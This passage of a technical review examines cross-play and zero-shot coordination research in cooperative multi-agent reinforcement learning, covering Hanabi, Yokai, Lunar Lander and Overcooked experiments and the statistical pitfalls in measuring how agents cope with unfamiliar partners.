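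This process depends on both sides adapting. The replacement partners do not adapt, and they start each episode at a random point in their cycle. For example, one that plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on might begin partway through. No agent can reliably predict such a partner's first action, so some loss was unavoidable when these partners joined the team. To test whether agents could do better, Tessera and colleagues trained new ones with the cycling partners from the start. Agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, those without memory did worse, and the blind agents failed. The original agents' networks were therefore capable of using observations, but the agents had ignored them because they could succeed without them.

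In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to 37 scenarios from widely used benchmarks. Memory significantly improved returns in 16 scenarios (43%). In 24 (65%), agents' simultaneous actions were linked in ways that their current observations did not explain, as can happen when agents settle into fixed roles. The researchers warn that such links can be brittle, but they did not test the agents with new partners.

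All five layouts of the original Overcooked showed these links, and memory did not improve returns in any of them. These agents played only with the partners they had trained with, so they had little left to learn about them. Memory may still help in Overcooked with unfamiliar partners. CooT played with such partners on Coordination Ring, and its returns rose after the first episode.

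## Hanabi and Yokai: conventions that differ between runs

Swapping teammates lowered scores in laser tag and StarCraft, but the scores do not show which habits clashed. Researchers can see some of the clashes directly in Hanabi, the card game from JaxAHT's benchmark, because many of the agents' conventions are about what a hint means.

### What a colour hint can mean

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players work together to build a stack of each colour in order, and score a point for each card they place, up to 25. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, which only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and discarding a card restores one. The game ends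 after three wrong plays.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calculates that players can give at most 29 hints per game, too few to fully identify all the cards they want to play. Good players therefore make each hint mean more than it literally states. If your partner points out your only red card, they may mean that you can play it now. A hint must be true, but the rules do not specify what the recipient should do next.

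Agents that train together in Hanabi can settle on any meaning for a hint that works. Bard and colleagues trained agents several times with the same method and found that runs with similar scores had learned different conventions. In one run, a colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard its fourth card, while in another it indicated which card to play. If agents from these two runs are paired, an agent from the second may hint a colour to get a card played, and its partner may discard one instead.

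Bard and colleagues paired ten of these agents with each other and with an agent trained by another method, Rainbow. All scored about 20 or more with copies of themselves, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any other agent. Separate Rainbow runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using number hints to signal that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this is partly because Rainbow agents remember only the last action, which leaves few possible strategies. A test that swapped players only between Rainbow runs would have missed how badly Rainbow agents play with other agents.

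### Other-Play in the lever game

Other-Play aims to stop arbitrary conventions from forming. Hu and colleagues explain it with the lever game, in which two players score only if they pull the same lever. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Strangers do best to pull the 0.9 lever because it stands out from the others. If all ten levers were worth 1 point, strangers could only guess, and would average 0.1 points.

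In ordinary self-play, an agent that always pulls lever 3 has a partner that does the same, so it scores 1. Other-Play relabels the partner's view at random, using a symmetry of the game, which is any renaming that leaves the game unchanged. Shuffling the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but moving the 0.9 lever is not. The training objective is the average return over all symmetries φ:

maximise E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

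Here π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies, and φ(π₂) is the second policy after relabelling. If an agent always pulls lever 3, its partner is now equally likely to pull any of the nine 1-point levers, so the agent averages 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11.

More generally, suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability q. They both choose from the other nine with probability (1 − q)², and then match one time in nine. Their average score is

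(1 − q)² / 9 + 0.9q²

This is 0.11 when q is 0 and 0.9 when q is 1, and no value of q in between gives more than 0.9. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Self-play score | Other-Play score |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the same 1-point lever** | 1 | 0.11 |
| **A random 1-point lever** | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| **Always the 0.9 lever** | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The symmetries in Hanabi are the 120 ways of renaming the five colours. Other-Play gives each player its own random renaming in every training game, so a hint that looks blue to one player may look red to the other. A code that gives each colour its own meaning can work in self-play, but it fails under this renaming.

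### Cross-play scores in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They also tested a version of SAD with an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or neither for certain. For each combination, they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and paired every agent with every other for 10,000 games.

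| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SAD** | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| **SAD with Other-Play** | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| **SAD with auxiliary task** | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| **SAD with both** | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The self-play scores are almost the same, so the differences in cross-play can't be predicted from them. The SAD agents lost 89% of their score when partners were swapped, while the SAD agents with both additions lost only 8%, measured by the proportional loss used for laser tag.

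In the matrix for plain SAD, only the scores on the diagonal are high. With Other-Play, there is also a block of nearly perfect scores among agents with the simplest network design. Agents with larger networks developed more varied strategies and scored lower with each other. The benefit of Other-Play therefore depended on the network design, an implementation detail.

A single agent can also have a large effect on these averages. Removing the worst of the 12 agents trained with the auxiliary task raises their cross-play average from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other 11. Without the worst agent in each group, the gain from adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task shrinks from 4.4 points to 1.4. Leaving such agents out is not necessarily fairer, though, because occasionally producing an agent that no other agent can work with is a weakness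 in a method.

### How two agents read the same hint

To find out what the agents had learned, Hu and colleagues recorded how often they played or discarded the card in each position immediately after each kind of hint, using 1,000 self-play games per agent. In each group, they compared the agent that had the best cross-play score to its worst partner.

The best SAD agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its worst partner took it to mean "play your second card". Such a misunderstanding can lose the team one of its three lives.

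Other-Play eliminated codes of this kind. Its best agent used colour hints mainly to tell the partner to keep a card, or to narrow down what a card was before giving a number hint. But the worst partner in the same group used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Renaming the colours cannot disrupt that convention, because the convention treats all colours alike.

These records are only a rough guide to the agents' conventions, because they average over many situations in which the same hint could call for different responses. They can still reveal differences that don't show up in the scores. In a smaller experiment, Hu and colleagues trained two populations of four agents, each agent playing with the others in its population. Pairs from the same population averaged about 23.4 points, and pairs from different populations about 20. The loss was modest even though the two populations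 used colour hints in very different ways. The agents could still work together because they seldom gave such hints.

Hu and colleagues also tried a method related to the one that had reduced the losses in laser tag. Starting from a random player, they trained a series of agents, each as a best response to a pool of all the earlier ones. In Hanabi, this was slow and worked poorly. After five levels, the agents averaged 7.2 points in self-play and 2.0 in cross-play.

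Finally, 20 members of a board game club played one game with each of two agents. One had trained with both Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and the other was an existing self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, even though the self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed.

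### When Other-Play has several solutions

Other-Play can still leave a choice between incompatible policies. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a two-round game in which two players each choose one of two levers. The players gain 1 point if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before making a second.

With the levers relabelled, the players can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can guarantee another match by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they miss, they guess again. Either plan averages 0.5 points, because the guesses average zero and half of all games end with a guaranteed match. But when one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round is always followed by a mismatch, so the pair averages −0.5. Some Other-Play runs learned to repeat, and others learned to switch.

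Treutlein and colleagues suggest that choices like this, rather than imperfect training, may explain the gap of more than 8 points between self-play and cross-play for SAD with Other-Play. In their small games, they solved the problem by training several policies and using a shared scoring function to pick one. They consider this solution unsatisfactory because builders who agree on an arbitrary scoring function have already coordinated in the way that zero-shot coordination is supposed to rule out.

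They therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which builders may share high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code. Nearly all cross-play experiments fail to meet it because they use one program and change only the seed.

A single training parameter can greatly affect cross-play scores. Forkel and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with independent PPO, which has no special technique for coordination. They varied the entropy coefficient, which sets how strongly training rewards unpredictable actions. After training, the agents always took their most probable action. Raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. In the four-player game, agents trained with the lower value averaged 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play.

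Agents trained with different coefficients were almost fully compatible if both coefficients were high enough and close together. The minimum depended on the network, and agents without a memory network needed much larger values. Two builders could therefore use the same algorithm and still produce incompatible agents.

### Yokai

Scores in two-player Hanabi are so close to the maximum that they leave little room to compare methods. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cooperative card game, in which players must group face-down cards by colour. In the smallest version, two players have nine cards in three colours. On each turn, a player looks at two cards privately, moves one, and then either turns up a new hint card or places a revealed one on a card on the table. A hint may show several colours and, unlike in Hanabi, can be false.

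In Yokai, a player can end the game instead of taking a turn. If the cards of each colour are together in one group, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down. With four hint cards, a team could in theory earn 20 points by ending the game immediately, whereas using all four correctly earns 4. But a team that ends the game before the colours are grouped forfeits these points, so each player has to work out from the other's moves what they both know. For example, if your partner looks at two cards and puts one beside the other, they are probably the same colour.

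As in Hanabi, agents in Yokai can attach arbitrary meanings to colours, but they can also use locations, for example by always gathering one colour in the same part of the table. Ruhdorfer and colleagues therefore applied Other-Play with two kinds of relabelling, renaming the colours and rotating the table by a quarter, half or three-quarter turn. They trained 12 agents with each method.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
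|---|---|---|
| **Independent PPO** | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| **Independent PPO, high entropy** | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| **Other-Play, colours only** | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| **Other-Play, rotations only** | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| **Other-Play, both** | 6.6 | 4.8 |

Renaming the colours worked in Hanabi but hardly helps in Yokai, where nearly all the benefit comes from rotating the table. A builder therefore has to know which symmetries matter in a particular game. Even with both symmetries, teams from different runs ended the game early and won in only 63% of games, compared with 84% for teams that had trained together. The best method also differed between the games, since high entropy had done better than Other-Play in Hanabi.

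These results come from an easier version of the game, in which agents could always see the colours of cards they had already looked at. Without this help, Other-Play agents with the same network scored zero. The experiment therefore tests coordination but not memory, which is a large part of the challenge for human players.

### Do seeds stand in for builders?

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (August 2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues used Yokai to test whether pairing agents that differ only in their training seed is a fair guide to how agents built by different teams would coordinate. Ideally, several teams would each implement a method from its description. Because that would be very expensive, the researchers imitated it by varying the details of a single program.

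Training Other-Play agents with independent PPO in 22 implementations, with eight seeds each, produced 176 policies. The implementations differed in things such as network type, starting weights, number of layers, learning-rate schedule and how much later rewards counted in training.

They then discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 points in self-play, to avoid mistaking incompetence for clashing conventions. The filter is also realistic, because builders can measure self-play before pairing their agents with anyone else's. But it means the result applies only to implementations that work in self-play.

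Wolski and colleagues compared cross-play between seeds of the same implementation with cross-play between different implementations:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Different seeds, same implementation** | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| **Different implementations** | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04 points, and the intervals overlap. They concluded that cross-play between seeds is a reasonable substitute for cross-play between implementations. However, this result does not rule out a real difference. If the two averages were independent, the data would be compatible with a loss of up to about 0.33 points, or 7% of the score. This estimate is rough because both averages use the same agents, but it suggests a large loss is unlikely.

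The result also does not show that the agents coordinate as well with strangers as with their training partners. Both averages come from pairs of agents that trained separately, so they could be equal even if all such pairs did much worse than pairs that trained together.

### Counting pairings that share an agent

A cross-play matrix of eight seeds has 56 off-diagonal cells, but these results are not independent because each agent appears in 14 of them. Forkel and colleagues point out that most earlier work ignores this when calculating margins of error.

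Suppose seven of eight agents score 5 with each other, and the eighth scores 0 with everyone. The matrix has 14 zeros and 42 fives, for an average of 3.75. Treating the cells as independent gives a standard error of about 0.29, which is far too small because all 14 zeros come from one agent, and another set of eight seeds might contain no such agent or several.

Forkel and colleagues propose using each agent in only one pairing. The eight agents then form four separate pairs, one scoring 0 and three scoring 5. The average is still 3.75, but the standard error is 1.25, more than four times as large. Researchers must therefore train many more agents to get a precise result. Forkel and colleagues used the older calculation for their main Hanabi results, partly because training a single agent took more than 40 hours.

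Wolski and colleagues adapted the solution by letting each agent play with only one partner from each implementation. An agent could still appear in ten pairings with agents from other implementations, so the narrow interval for that average may need to be somewhat wider.

Cross-play scores in Yokai also tended to form several clusters instead of spreading around a single average, as would be expected if pairs either share a convention or do not. In Treutlein and colleagues' two-round lever game, for instance, every pair averages either 0.5 or −0.5. If half the runs learn each plan, the overall average is close to 0, even though no pair scores near 0 on average.

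With too few seeds, researchers can miss a cluster. If one run in five learns an unusual convention, the chance that no run learns it is 41% with four seeds and still 17% with eight. Wolski and colleagues chose eight seeds per implementation as a compromise, because training each agent took up to nine hours.

In one of the 11 implementations that Wolski and colleagues kept, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. The researchers warn that the usual method, in which every agent plays every other, could make the whole implementation look bad because these three would appear in so many pairings. But using each agent only once does not reduce their expected share. At least one weak agent appears in 64% of all possible pairs, and the average is the same when the eight agents are split randomly into four pairs. Using each agent once corrects the margin of error but not the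 average score, so the scores of individual agents are also worth checking.

### What the implementations had in common

Wolski and colleagues tested one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method, and they note that the result may not hold for others. Their implementations were also all variants of one program, so they may have been more alike than implementations built separately. Builders working from a written description could disagree about more basic choices, such as which symmetries to use. In Ruhdorfer and colleagues' experiment, that choice changed the cross-play score from 2.1 to 4.8.

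The competence threshold may also have removed most of the variation between implementations in the entropy coefficient, which mattered so much in Hanabi. Wolski and colleagues initially tried coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05, and the higher value consistently improved self-play. With the lower value, Ruhdorfer and colleagues' Other-Play agents averaged only 3.3 in self-play, which would have failed the threshold of 5.

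All the agents had also trained with Other-Play, which prepares them for partners that also avoid arbitrary conventions but does not teach them to learn a partner's convention. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) notes that agents trained for zero-shot coordination have had limited success in ad hoc teamwork. Two earlier projects, Lifelong Hanabi and Any-Play, proposed pairing agents trained with different algorithms, a test closer to ad hoc teamwork.

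## Lunar Lander: partners produced by a different training procedure

An agent may work well with unfamiliar partners, but only if they were trained in the same way as the partners it learned with. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tested for this in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* by pairing agents with partners from four training procedures. This is a harder test than CooT's experiment, where hidden rewards shaped most of the partners in both populations.

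The experiment used a modified version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. One player switches the main engine on and off, while the other fires the left or right side thruster. Neither can land the craft alone. The team gains points as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and straightens up, and loses points for using fuel. A landing adds 100 points and a crash deducts 100. Landing outside the target zone deducts at least 25. For comparison, agents that had learned to fly the whole craft by themselves averaged 286 points.

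The learner always controls the main engine. It sees the craft's position, speed and tilt, and which side thruster its partner has just fired.

### Four families of partners

Simmons and colleagues built four families of side-thruster partners:

- Human-limited partners have slow reactions and imprecise perception. Each one takes about 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to act, then has to wait before acting again. It notices a change in speed or tilt only when the change is large enough. These partners learned to fly the whole craft alone under these limits, and only their side-thruster actions count when they join a team.
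- Population-based training produces a group of 46 agents. Each learner trains with the other 45, meeting one frozen partner per episode.
- The third family uses saved checkpoints, as in Fictitious Co-Play. Simmons and colleagues trained 15 side-thruster agents and saved each at 33%, 66% and 100% of its peak performance. The usual method saves agents from the very start of training, but here such partners crashed too often for a learner to learn anything.
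- Joint training starts both players from scratch and lets them adapt to each other. They take turns learning, switching every 20,000 time steps.

The first three methods each gave the learner 45 training partners, so the number of partners cannot explain differences between them. Joint training gave the learner only one partner. The jointly trained learners also started with no flying experience, unlike the others, so their lower scores may not be due to their partners alone.

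For each learner, the matched family consists of new partners from the procedure that produced its training partners, and the other three families are held out. Unlike the matched pairs in the Overcooked test, learners and their matched partners here have not trained together. Any extra difficulty with a held-out family therefore comes from the change of procedure, not from losing a familiar partner. The exception is joint training, where one of the 15 matched partners is the learner's own training partner.

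### Returns with matched and held-out families

Simmons and colleagues trained ten learners with each method. Every learner played with 15 partners from each family, starting twice from each of 20 fixed positions with each partner. That makes 6,000 episodes for each combination of method and family, and 96,000 in total.

| Learner trained with | Matched family | Held-out families | Change | 95% confidence interval |
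|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human-limited partners** | 203.4 | 266.6 | +63.1 | +23.1 to +125.3 |
| **Population-based training** | 277.9 | 242.9 | −34.9 | −58.3 to −15.8 |
| **Saved checkpoints** | 280.1 | 232.6 | −47.6 | −70.7 to −28.9 |
| **Joint training** | 242.7 | 222.7 | −19.9 | −51.1 to +5.5 |

The learner trained with human-limited partners did better when paired with partners from other families. The two population methods did worse, though the drop for joint training was indistinguishable from zero. Simmons and colleagues concluded that the population-trained learners depend on the procedure that generated their partners, and that their own learner does not.

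Simmons and colleagues calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling both the learners and the partners, to account for each appearing in many pairings. The first interval is especially wide because average returns vary so much among the human-limited partners, with a standard deviation of more than 100 points from partner to partner, compared with 7 to 29 in the other families. With only 15 partners, that variation alone gives a standard error of about 26 points, enough for an interval roughly 100 points wide. Running more episodes with the same partners would hardly narrow it.

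### When one family is harder than the others

Every learner scored worst with the human-limited partners. The learner that trained with them therefore starts from the lowest matched score and has the most room to improve. Simmons and colleagues point this out and warn against comparing changes in score across learners.

The problem is large enough to produce the whole pattern of gains and losses. Averaged over all four kinds of learner, returns were about 188 with human-limited partners and 262 with the other families. If four identical learners earned exactly these returns regardless of their training partners, the one assigned to the human-limited family would go from 188 with its training partners to 262 with held-out partners, a gain of 74. Each of the others would fall from 262 to an average of 237, because one of its three held-out families is the human-limited one.

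| Learner trained with | Change if all learners were identical | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-limited partners** | +74 | +63.1 |
| **Population-based training** | −25 | −34.9 |
| **Saved checkpoints** | −25 | −47.6 |
| **Joint training** | −25 | −19.9 |

The gain of 63.1 is slightly smaller than identical learners would show, so it is not evidence that training with human-limited partners makes an agent less dependent on where its partners come from.

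The hard family also exaggerates the other learners' losses. Without it, the published averages imply that population-based training falls by about 10 points, saved checkpoints fall by about 22, and joint training rises by about 5. These changes still partly reflect how difficult the partners are, because the jointly trained partners are harder to play with than those in the other two remaining families.

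For a fairer comparison, Simmons and colleagues tested their learner and each rival with the same partners, the 30 in the two families that neither had trained with. Their learner scored 4.5 points less than the one from population-based training and 4.0 more than the one from saved checkpoints, but both intervals include zero. It beat the jointly trained learner by 27.5 points (interval 8.7 to 52.7). Training with slow, imprecise partners therefore did not detectably lower the learner's score with more capable ones, but it gave no detectable advantage over the two population methods either.

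### Comparing matched and swapped families fairly

Leaving out both learners' own families makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the matched pairings that could show specialisation. Another way to cancel differences in difficulty is to take two learners and their two families, and compare the total score of the two matched pairings with that of the two swapped ones. Each learner and each family appears once in each total, so a family that is 70 points harder lowers both totals by 70.

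The published averages and differences are enough to do this for Simmons and colleagues' learner and each rival. Each pair in the table lists the return with the rival's partners first, then the return with human-limited partners.

| Rival method | Matched pairings | Swapped pairings | Average loss from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Population-based training** | 277.9 and 203.4 | 273.0 and 192.9 | 8 |
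| **Saved checkpoints** | 280.1 and 203.4 | 276.6 and 182.6 | 12 |
| **Joint training** | 242.7 and 203.4 | 250.2 and 173.5 | 11 |

Swapping lowers scores by 8 to 12 points on average, far less than the 74-point difference in difficulty between the families. These small losses are uncertain. With human-limited partners, for example, the learner trained with such partners beat the one from population-based training by 10.5 points, but the interval runs from −7.1 to +30.5. It beat the other two learners by more, 20.8 and 29.9 points, and those intervals exclude zero.

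This calculation does not show which learner in a pair has specialised, because a loss appears if either one has. But it gives no reason to exempt the learner trained with human-limited partners, which, like the others, may do somewhat better with the kind of partner it trained with.

It would also help to train a best response to each partner, to estimate how well any teammate could do with it. The human-limited agents averaged only 109 points when flying alone, so some may be too clumsy for any teammate to land with reliably. Best responses could distinguish these partners from ones that fit the learner poorly. BR-prox could be a misleading score here, because returns in this game can be negative. A learner that earns −50 with a partner whose best response earns −25 would have a BR-prox of 2, although it did worse. Subtracting one return from the other avoids this problem.

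### State blocking and partners from other methods

The same issues arise in Overcooked. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, paired learners from six methods with partners from each of the others. Their own method, State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), produces varied partners by penalising them for approaching particular situations in the game. If s̃ is the blocked state and s′ is the state the team reaches, the partner's reward is

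r̃ = r − α / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε)

Here, r is the ordinary reward, α sets the size of the penalty, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A cook that loses points for using one passage has to find another route. SBC gradually stops blocking states that are essential to the task, such as picking up a plate. The learner trains with these partners and with copies of itself, and it never learns which state is blocked.

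Kang and colleagues tested SBC on Overcooked and on Multi-Destination Spread, in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to divide the goals among the agents, so separate runs can easily settle on incompatible ones. The table shows each method's average return when the learner is paired with copies of itself and with partners trained by the same method from other seeds. IPPO is ordinary self-play. GAMMA trains with partners drawn from a learned model of behaviour, and E3T trains with copies of the learner that sometimes act at random.

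| Method | Spread: copies | Spread: other seeds | Coordination Ring: copies | Coordination Ring: other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IPPO** | 990.0 | 77.4 | 287 | 41 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 987.0 | 236.3 | 159 | 166 |
| **MEP** | 960.0 | 127.6 | 142 | 143 |
| **GAMMA** | 942.5 | 146.1 | 143 | 142 |
| **E3T** | 990.0 | 130.8 | 181 | 98 |
| **SBC** | 982.0 | 957.2 | 333 | 316 |

In Spread, IPPO lost 92% of its return when only the seed changed, while SBC lost less than 3%. Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and GAMMA scored about the same on Coordination Ring with partners from other seeds as with copies of themselves. This is weaker evidence of flexibility than it seems. These methods train the learner with a separate population of partners, so a copy of the learner is also unfamiliar to it, and its score with copies does not show how well it plays with the partners it trained with.

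Kang and colleagues then made a matrix for each task, with the learners' methods as rows and the partners' methods as columns. On the diagonal, learners and partners share a method but come from different seeds, so these results correspond to the matched families in Lunar Lander. Most of the earlier methods scored substantially lower off the diagonal than on it, in both Spread and Overcooked. SBC had the highest average score with partners from other methods, and often scored higher with those partners than learners from the partners' own method did.

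The drops in the earlier methods' rows have the same weakness as the changes in Lunar Lander, because the methods produce partners of very different ability. On Asymmetric Advantages, an Overcooked layout, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 479 points with other seeds of its own method, while MEP averaged 64 with its own. A Fictitious Co-Play learner paired with MEP partners would probably score lower even if their habits suited it perfectly. Low scores on the diagonal can instead hide a drop. On Coordination Ring, IPPO's score is already so low after a change of seed that a further change of method might not visibly reduce it.

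SBC's lead over the partners' own methods is better evidence, because the learners being compared had the same partners. But the lead could come from general skill as well as adaptability. On Counter Circuit, SBC averaged 246 with copies of itself, while the best of the other methods averaged 158. Kang and colleagues also tuned SBC's penalty settings separately for each layout, in experiments that measured cross-play.

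The loss in return from changing training methods also depends on which method replaces the original. In the StarCraft battle where ten soldiers fought eleven, mixing VDN teams with MAPPO teams lowered the average return by 3.4 points, but Wang, Durugkar and colleagues found a loss of only 0.9 points when they mixed VDN teams with QMIX teams. QMIX is closely related to VDN, which may explain the smaller loss. A test with one new training method can therefore miss a dependence that a test with another would reveal.

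### Rankings that change with the partners

A change of method can also reverse the order of the learners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports results from pairing a wide range of Hanabi agents. One of the strongest was trained with off-belief learning, which builds policies in levels. The lowest level plays using only the literal information in the hints, and an agent at each later level assumes that its partner follows the policy from the level below. The table compares the fourth level with two other methods, both using the auxiliary task described for Hanabi.

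| Method | Copies | Other runs of the same method | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| **Other-Play** | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| **Any-Play** | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |

Off-belief learning ranks first of the three agents with partners from its own method and last with partners from other methods. Each agent's score falls by 6 to 10 points with partners from other methods, which must be partly due to weak partners, since one player in the pool made random legal moves. But the three agents faced almost the same pool, so weak partners do not explain why the ranking changed. In Yokai, by contrast, Wolski and colleagues found almost no difference when they changed the implementation but kept the method.

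### From artificial partners to people

Simmons and colleagues chose human-like limits because they ultimately want agents that work well with people. In a pilot, 20 people new to the game each flew the whole craft alone ten times. The researchers compared their play with that of human-limited and unlimited agents on 22 measures. On a combined distance measure, the human-limited agents were 4.1 from the people and the unlimited agents were 7.4 from them. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.2 apart.

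The limits reproduced some human habits closely. People held a side thruster on for an average of 299 milliseconds, compared with 280 for the human-limited agents and 47 for the unlimited ones. But the human-limited agents corrected a tilt after 131 milliseconds, less than half the time people took. Their average scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 50 compared with 211 for people. Even this unusually varied family of agents therefore covers only part of the range of human ability.

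Simmons and colleagues plan to test the learners with 100 people. For each method, each person will play 20 episodes with one of ten separately trained learners, so the results should not depend on a single lucky training run. Their paper, published in October 2026, contains no results from this study, and none seem to have appeared by early December.

Evidence from other studies is mixed on whether tests with artificial partners predict results with people. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play with seven kinds of agent. SBC scored highest on all five Overcooked layouts, and it had also scored highest on average with partners produced by other methods. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a learner with varied partners in many different kitchens. It came first both in cross-play between seeds and in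 games with 73 people. However, the two kinds of test can agree on the best method and still rank the others differently. In Siu and colleagues' study of 241 people, cross-play scores only weakly to moderately predicted which Hanabi agents people preferred, though people may prefer an agent for reasons other than its score.

The Lunar Lander study will also have to specify which cross-play ranking it is testing. The learner trained with human-limited partners leads population-based training by 24 points in average return with held-out families, but trails it by about one point (250.8 to 251.7) in average return with all four families.

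## Familiar against held-out partners: measuring the learner's own loss

Most learners in the Lunar Lander experiment had never met their matched partners. A more direct measure of memorisation uses the partners a learner actually trained with. Researchers score the learner with those partners, score it again with held-out ones, and subtract:

loss = average of J(a, p) over training partners p − average of J(a, q) over held-out partners q

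In the signalling game, the Bob who has stored two codes loses about 30 points when he meets Alice 3, while the Bob who learns each code as he plays loses nothing. Real experiments rarely show such a clear difference because some partners are harder to play with than others, as in Lunar Lander.

### Partners written as program code

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for five kinds of learner in four games. The paper's own method, PopGen, uses a language model to invent training partners that are meant to differ in strategy, not just in superficial details such as their route round the kitchen.

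From a description of the game, the language model generates about twice as many playing styles as the researchers need. One style for Overcooked is an "onion-to-pot master". In response to a second prompt, the model merges the proposed styles and keeps the best. It then writes each one as a Python function that turns the partner's observations into an action.

To check the program, the researchers run it for several episodes with a fixed teammate, and a model that can interpret images checks whether each episode shows the intended style. If too few do, another model suggests corrections and the language model revises the program, for up to five attempts. From new starting positions, 57% of episodes matched the description after the first attempt and 66% after the best one, so many partners followed their descriptions only loosely. The researchers also had the language model write a reward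 for each style and trained a partner to maximise it. This took 48 minutes per partner instead of eight seconds, and only 43% of episodes matched.

The learner, PopPlay, trains with four of the program partners and plays more often with the ones it handles badly. The other four learners train with populations from ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. For each game, the researchers also designed four held-out partners that follow fixed rules. They did not use a language model to design these partners or show them to PopGen.

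### Large losses in Overcooked, almost none in foraging

The table gives average returns in Overcooked and level-based foraging.

| Training population | Overcooked: training partners | Overcooked: held-out partners | Foraging: training partners | Foraging: held-out partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | 133.8 | 63.4 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | 157.3 | 40.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
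| **MEP** | 126.1 | 33.8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| **CoMeDi** | 313.0 | 86.3 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| **PopPlay** | 211.7 | 120.9 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In Overcooked, the learners from Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi lost nearly three-quarters of their return with held-out partners, the self-play learner lost about half, and the PopPlay learner lost 43%. These figures are rough because each average comes from only five training runs. The self-play learner's return with its training partners has a standard deviation of 151, which is larger than its average return. CoMeDi's loss is the clearest, since its standard deviations are 75 and 31.

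The sizes of the losses are not directly comparable between methods, because each learner's first score comes from a different set of partners. CoMeDi's partners may have been more skilled. CoMeDi's learner is also unusual in that it never plays with its training partners during training. Instead, it plays with copies of itself and imitates recordings of those partners.

The foraging results do not show that the learners generalised. Three of the four held-out foraging partners either consider the learner's position when choosing food or wait for the learner to arrive, so they may suit almost any teammate. MEP and CoMeDi scored higher with them than with their own training partners, which suggests that the held-out partners were easier to work with. ROTATE's foraging partners were also largely interchangeable, so a stored response could have worked here too. Training best responses to the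 held-out partners would have helped to settle this, but Teiletche and colleagues did not do so.

A third game asks two players to meet at any one of four landmarks. The self-play learner's score fell from 1.60 with familiar partners to 1.01 with held-out ones, out of a maximum of 2, and the Fictitious Co-Play learner's fell from 1.68 to 0.93. The researchers traced this to the training partners. On average, the four policies in a self-play population favoured only 2.8 different landmarks, and in one population all four favoured the same one. Both learners still scored 2 with a held-out partner that goes to the landmark nearest the learner, but they did badly with partners that committed to a distant landmark.

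### Cooks that never load an onion

The returns with each held-out cook show where the Overcooked losses came from.

| Held-out partner | Self-play | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi | PopPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loads onions but doesn't start the pot** | 12 | 12 | 17 | 11 | 36 |
| **Loads onions and starts the pot** | 242 | 150 | 113 | 81 | 341 |
| **Fetches a dish and serves** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 141 | 53 |
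| **Waits for the soup, then serves** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 112 | 53 |

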